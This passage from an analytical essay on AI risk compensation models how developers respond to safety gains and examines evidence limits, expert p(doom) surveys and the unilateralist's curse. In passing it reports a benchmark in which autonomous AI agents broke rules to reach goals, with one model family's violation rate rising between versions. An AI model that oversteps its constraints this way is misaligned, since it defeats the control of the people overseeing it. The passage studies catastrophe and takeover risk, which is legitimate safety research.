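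Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve this quickly, because every safety measure depends on fallible people. Safety also gets steadily harder to improve as it nears perfection, since each improvement requires more precision, while causing damage requires none. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, danger might get ahead for a while by chance. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't make a failure certain.

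The argument also depends on judging each choice by the first failure alone. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty with an example of a terrorist who is certain to attack a town and a city, and will also attack a village unless someone prevents it. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, but is obviously right. Similarly, refusing the chalk does little good if the climber breaks her ankle, recovers and then climbs to the fatal height anyway. Withholding safety measures helps only if an early failure stops people from building more powerful AI or changes how they go about it.

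The value of allowing small failures depends heavily on how much people learn from them, and Cappelen and colleagues are sceptical about this kind of learning. One objection is that a larger first failure would teach people more than a minor one. They reply that the case against chalk applies again to every later climb, and that people may be too slow to apply what they learn. If they are right, early failures have less value as lessons, and the case for allowing them has to rest on the failures' ability to stop development.

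Even the "small" failures in the argument would be terrible, because Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they say other definitions would work too. None of the incidents of 2026 came close to this. Developers can also learn from failures that harm nobody, which is why they test models before release. The worry about losing lessons applies mainly to safety work that hides a problem, for example by training a model to stop showing the first symptom without removing the cause. A test that exposes a problem and helps researchers trace its cause prevents harm without losing the lesson.

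In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that it overlooks the main safety measure that people like Yudkowsky propose, pausing or stopping development. A climber who stops at four feet never reaches the fatal height. This objection limits the argument to measures that allow development to continue. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the argument's possible consequences.

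### Transfer and the offset

The better lessons transfer from weaker systems to stronger ones, the more the evidence from roads and markets applies to advanced AI. If they transfer well, a company that took too much risk would see more incidents in its weaker systems and could correct itself before the decisive attempt, as drivers and regulators do when deaths rise. If they transfer poorly, the company learns little from those incidents about the risk that matters most, but it may still grow more confident as they become rarer.

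Suppose a company's first critical try would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. New safety work cuts the rate of incidents in its weaker systems by 80 percent. The company assumes that the whole improvement will carry over, and responds by building a more capable system that doubles whatever risk remains. If t is the share of the improvement that really carries over, then

risk = 10% × (1 − 0.8 × t) × 2

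If the whole improvement carries over, the risk is 4 percent, compared with 2 percent if the company hadn't changed its plans. The offset is a quarter, a partial offset of the sort researchers often find on roads. If only a quarter of the improvement carries over, the risk is 16 percent, compared with 8 percent without the change of plans. The offset is then 4, and the safety work has made a catastrophe more likely. In this example, the company's response leaves it worse off than before unless at least 62.5 percent of the improvement carries over.

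A company decides based on how well it expects lessons from weaker AI systems to apply to stronger ones, so it would make the same decision whether or not that expectation is correct. Its record with weaker systems would look equally good either way. Its best warning would be a failure in a slightly stronger system that its experience with weaker ones had given it no reason to expect.

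## Estimating a risk that has never materialised

A company that has never suffered a catastrophe has to decide how much evidence of safety its clean record provides. Doctors face the same question when a new operation or drug has harmed nobody so far, and statisticians have given them a simple rule for answering it.

### The rule of three

Suppose every trial carries the same probability of disaster, p, and no trial affects another. The chance of getting through n trials without a disaster is then (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out a value of p if it would have made such a clean record less than 5 percent likely. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

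(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 100 trials without a disaster, the risk could still be as high as about 3 percent per trial, at 95 percent confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their keyhole operations had no complications. To show that a risk is below 1 in 1,000, a surgeon would need about 3,000 operations without a complication.

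The 3 percent is an upper limit, and a best guess would usually be lower. How much lower depends on what people believed beforehand, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. In their example, a dye that radiologists had long used caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye caused none in its first 167. By the rule of three, the new dye's risk could be as high as 1.8 percent, 12 times that of the old one. But radiologists had no reason to expect it to be so much worse. If they start out believing that it is probably about as risky as the old dye, the upper limit falls to 0.11 percent and the best guess is 0.022 percent.

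Statisticians who want to avoid such judgements can start from a "neutral" assumption instead, but several are in common use and they give different results. After only 10 cases in which the event did not occur, the upper limit on the risk ranges from almost zero to 24 percent. When an event has never happened, the estimate depends largely on the starting assumption.

Tests of AI models have the same weakness. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer either once in 1,000 attempts or once in 2,000. If testers think both rates equally likely and then get no harmful answers in 520 attempts, their confidence in the lower rate should rise only from 50 to 56 percent. To be 95 percent sure, they would need about 5,900 attempts in a row without a harmful answer.

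### Why AI models are not comparable trials

The rule of three only works if the risk stays the same from one trial to the next. That is roughly true of a surgeon doing the same operation on similar patients. But AI developers release a new model because it can do things the old one couldn't, so the old model's good record is evidence about a different system.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) measured how much a record carries over between models. It tested older and newer versions from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios and counted how often the agents broke rules to reach a goal. The rate fell in five families and rose in four, including an increase from 40 to 63 percent between two versions of xAI's Grok. Most of the other changes were small enough to be due to chance, so the typical new model was neither clearly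 better nor clearly worse. But a customer who relied on the old Grok's record would have greatly underestimated how often the new one broke rules.

The danger may also be concentrated at the end. In Gan's model, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, and three quarters of its total hazard falls in the last three. About 71 percent of these takeoffs would get through the first 15 months safely. If a developer treated those months as 15 comparable trials, the exact version of the rule would put the risk at no more than 18 percent a month, but the average over the last three months would be 29 percent a month. Gan assumed this pattern rather than measuring it, but it shows how a calculation made in good faith from a clean record can underestimate later risk.

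Even if the years since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 were comparable, there are only about four of them, so the same calculation can't rule out a yearly risk of catastrophe as high as 53 percent. Hardly anyone believes the risk has been that high, but they base this on what they know about the models, not on the length of the record.

### Survivors always find a clean record

A disaster that would kill everyone poses another problem, because anyone alive to look back will find that it hasn't happened, however likely it was. Researchers call this an observation selection effect.

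Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) raised the problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, after fears that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York might destroy the planet. Similar collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years, but the Earth's survival is weak evidence that they are safe. If intelligent life took 4.6 billion years to evolve, its members would always find that their planet had survived that long, even if most regions of space were sterilised every thousand years. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore based their estimate on when planets formed instead of on the Earth's survival.

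Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, calculated how large the error could be. Imagine 1,000 worlds like ours. Over a million years, each has a 50 percent chance of an enormous volcanic eruption, which people survive only one time in ten. About 500 worlds have no eruption, and of the 500 that do, only about 50 still have people. That leaves 550 worlds with people, of which 50, or 1 in 11, have had an eruption. The real chance was 1 in 2, 5.5 times higher.

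The deadlier the event, the larger this gap. If nobody could survive an event, nobody could find one in their own past. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for such events. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that observers can't see. For example, geologists could never discover that an asteroid 100 kilometres wide had hit the Earth within the last million years. Astronomers can partly get around this by counting the asteroids that are still in space.

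### Does the shadow exist?

Later critics accept the arithmetic about the 550 worlds but reject the conclusion. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a game of Russian roulette with two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000, and the player picks one without knowing which. A player who survives the first round should be almost certain of holding the safer gun, even though a dead player could not have drawn any conclusion. Anyone who denies this has no reason to keep the same gun for a second round. Keeping it gives the player about a one in two chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about one in 1,000 for swapping.

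Survival is evidence that the risk is low. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this evidence exactly cancels the bias that Ćirković and colleagues found. Suppose people would survive only one eruption in ten. Geologists look back over 22 periods of a million years each and find two eruptions, a rate of 1 in 11. They want to know whether the true chance per period is 1 in 11 or 1 in 2.

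- Among worlds where people have survived, a record of two eruptions is about 15 times more likely if the true chance is 1 in 2. This is the anthropic shadow.
- But people would survive all 22 periods in about 15 percent of worlds if the chance is 1 in 11, and in only 2 worlds in a million if it is 1 in 2. Their survival is about 79,000 times more likely at the lower chance.

Together, these favour the lower chance by about 5,000 to 1. The geologists would get the same result for a harmless event, such as a coin landing heads twice in 22 tosses, so they can use the record without adjusting it.

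Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history from a planet in no danger. Unlike an Earthling, she could have found the Earth dead. But they have the same information about eruptions, and Thomas sees no reason for their estimates to differ. He expects some disagreement over one of his premises, that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people ever exist. The shadow does return in the essay on the Forum, but only if we assume many inhabited planets and compare ourselves solely with observers at the same point in their planets' histories. The essay's author thought that choice arbitrary.

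If Thomas is right, humanity's 200,000 years of survival are good evidence about natural dangers. By the rule of three, they put an upper bound of about 1.5 in 100,000 on the yearly risk of extinction from such causes. They provide almost no evidence about advanced AI, which didn't exist during those years, and Thomas notes that there is little to go on for new, technological kinds of catastrophe. The dispute would matter more if people had lived alongside very powerful AI for centuries without catastrophe, because Thomas would find that record reassuring and his opponents would still distrust it.

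### Outcomes beyond the data

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that a shortage of data can by itself make a catastrophe too likely to ignore. He was writing about climate change, where scientists don't know exactly how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled.

Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve and researchers know both its average and its standard deviation, which measures how widely it varies. The chance of a result at least five standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If they know the average but must estimate the standard deviation from ten observations, the true standard deviation may be larger than their estimate. The chance of a result at least five estimated standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3,700. A distribution in which extreme results become rarer this slowly has a fat tail.

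Weitzman combined the fat tail with the harm that extreme outcomes would do. Suppose each step up in severity is ten times as harmful but one-fifth as likely. If the mildest outcome adds 1 to the expected loss, the next adds 2, the next 4, and the total grows without limit. On these assumptions, a society should be willing to give up almost everything to avoid the worst outcomes. Ordinary years barely change the calculation because they contain so little information about extreme ones.

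William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the result depends on harm growing without limit. If harm stops growing at the fourth step, perhaps because everyone has died, the expected loss is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8, or 15, which is large but can be compared with the cost of prevention. Taken literally, Weitzman's result would also require people to spend nearly everything on preventing any conceivable catastrophe, including many that would compete for the same money.

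In Trammell's model, the developer treats a catastrophe as a loss of fixed size, so the expected loss stays finite. Weitzman's point about data still applies, because the developer has too little evidence to rule out a danger much greater than its best estimate.

### What experts believe

AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so estimates of the risk rest on theory and judgement, and they vary enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 percent, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree, and found that many skilled researchers knew little about the main ideas in AI safety.

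The best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question to an audience at Harvard. In February 2026, leaders and researchers in AI safety answered a broader question before a summit, and 59 of them let the organisers publish their answers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a figure from the forecasting site Metaculus.

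| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causing extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, with no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| Audience at a Harvard event, before it began | Almost the same, but with the word "unimpeded" added | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| 59 people at an AI safety summit, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with no cause specified | 25% | 34% |
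| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from any cause | Not reported | 5% |

These figures are estimates of different outcomes. Disempowerment includes futures in which people are alive but have lost control, so it should be more likely than extinction. AI accounts for only about 3 of the 5 percentage points in the Metaculus estimate. The samples also differ in ways that affect the answers, because people who think AI is very dangerous are more likely to work on safety or attend a public event about it, and people who think it is harmless are more likely to build it.

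A developer can therefore find a respectable estimate to support almost any plan. In Trammell's model with k = 1 and no cap on capability, for example, one expert might think that a system with C = 1 would carry a 5 percent risk, and another might think it would carry 50 percent. These estimates correspond to S of about 19.5 and 1.4. A developer who trusts the optimist will choose C of about 18.5, and one who trusts the pessimist will choose about 0.4. If the pessimist is right, choosing 18.5 leaves almost no chance of survival.

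*The Economics of p(doom)* examines how high a risk a planner acting for everyone should tolerate in return for faster growth, so it doesn't rely on any one estimate of the risk. This helps a government decide how cautious to be, but a developer still has to judge whether a particular system's risk is below that limit.

### A developer that overrates its own safety

Even a modest error about safety can do more damage than a lack of safety work. In Trammell's model with k = 1, the chance of survival is exp(−C/S). A developer that correctly believes S is 2 chooses C = 1 and survives 61 percent of the time. If S is 2 but the developer believes it is 4, it chooses C = 3, and the chance of survival falls to exp(−3/2), or 22 percent.

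The developer believes its chance of survival is 47 percent and its expected payoff is 1.89. Its real expected payoff is 0.89, which is less than the 1.21 it would have had with accurate beliefs and less than the 1 it would have had by deploying nothing risky.

A driver who overrated a new set of brakes would have some close calls, and a trader who overrated a hedge would lose money, so both could adjust. But this developer makes only one decision, and its result is the only evidence of whether S was 4 or 2. Surviving wouldn't reveal the error, since a developer with S = 2 still has a 22 percent chance of a good outcome and would probably take it as confirmation.

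The developer can also underestimate S. Suppose safety work has raised S to 4, but the developer doesn't trust the improvement and acts as if S were still 2. It keeps C at 1, and its chance of survival is exp(−1/4), or 78 percent. The table shows all four combinations.

| | Developer believes S is 2 and chooses C = 1 | Developer believes S is 4 and chooses C = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| S is really 2 | 61% | 22% |
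| S is really 4 | 78% | 47% |

The developer loses about as much by underrating safety as by overrating it. Underrating reduces its expected payoff from 1.89 to 1.56, a loss of 0.33, compared with 0.32 for overrating. But the two errors have very different effects on everyone else. A person who values life without the risky AI at 10 is better off when the developer underrates the AI's safety, and much worse off when the developer overrates it.

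Trammell concludes that researchers worried about compensation should prefer safety measures that reduce risk by more than people think. This is hard to arrange, because a developer usually has to know about a measure to use it. A commenter on his post suggested another option, which is to show people when a safety measure has achieved less than they believe.

A constant exaggeration is less harmful than one that grows. If the developer always believes S is twice its real value, the chance of survival is 22 percent when S is 2 and 17 percent when S is 4. Raising S from 2 to 4 therefore reduces survival by a little over a fifth, the same proportion as for a developer with accurate beliefs. The exaggeration lowers the developer's chances at both levels of S but doesn't strengthen compensation. Compensation becomes stronger if each new safety result is exaggerated more than the last.

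### Announced breakthroughs

In the table, real safety work moves a developer down a row, and a change in its beliefs moves it to the right. Developers respond to what they have heard, so an announced breakthrough can change their behaviour more than a real one. If a company reports an alignment breakthrough that doesn't work, developers who believe it will raise C from 1 to 3, and survival will fall from 61 to 22 percent. A real improvement that nobody noticed would leave C at 1 and raise survival to 78 percent.

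If the breakthrough is real and everyone believes it, survival falls to 47 percent, still more than twice as high as after a false one. Announcements are also more persuasive when they are hard to check. Drivers can test new brakes on an empty road, but developers can't test whether an alignment method prevents a takeover by a system that doesn't exist yet, so they have to rely on results from weaker systems, which may not apply to stronger ones.

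The company may believe its announcement. But it tried many things and published the result that looked best, and the best-looking of many results tends to look better than it really is.

### The most optimistic developer

With several developers, the one with the highest estimate of its own safety has the most influence on the danger everyone faces. Suppose S is really 2 and five developers estimate it at 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. Their average is correct, and if all of them acted on it, each would choose C = 1 and build a system with a 61 percent chance of being safe. But the most optimistic developer chooses C = 2, and its system alone lowers everyone's chance of survival to 37 percent, however cautious the others are.

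The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. It arises whenever any member of a group can act alone and the action affects all of them, even if every member means well. Suppose ten developers independently judge whether a dangerous system is safe to release, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one will release it is

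1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

With three developers it would be 27 percent. So the problem gets worse as more companies reach the frontier, even if none of them becomes less careful.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that someone who is about to act alone should consider why the others haven't. If the others have similar information, the person who wants to go ahead has probably overestimated the benefits or underestimated the risk. Real developers may be less prone to the curse than the calculation implies, because they read the same research and so their mistakes are not independent. But a company that holds back can lose its market to one that doesn't, which may make developers more prone to it. If any one developer could veto a release, the group would err towards caution, since the most pessimistic member would decide for all.

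### Shared evaluations

One reply to both problems is that much safety research helps people agree on how dangerous systems are, rather than making them safer directly. A commenter on Trammell's post argued that when developers hold back out of fear, the greatest danger comes from an outlier who isn't afraid, so anything that brings developers' estimates of the danger closer together makes everyone safer. He thought that a lot of technical safety work already does this, as do the tests that AI companies call evaluations. Trammell welcomed the idea and hoped it would stay that way.

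In the example of the five developers, suppose shared tests halve the distance between each estimate and the average. The most optimistic developer now believes S is 2.5 and chooses C = 1.5. The chance of survival rises from 37 to 47 percent, even though nobody has made any system safer and four of the five developers may not have changed their plans much.

The value of shared tests depends on how informative they are. If 520 attempts without a harmful answer barely distinguish a model that gives one every 1,000 attempts from a model that gives one every 2,000, they will do little to settle an argument about takeovers. A test that uncovers a serious flaw should be more persuasive, and the companies' reactions to the break-ins of 2026 suggest that it is.

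The benefit of agreement also depends on the accuracy of the shared estimate. If an impressive test result persuaded all five developers that S was 3, they would agree, but the chance of survival would be 37 percent, the same as when only one of them believed it.
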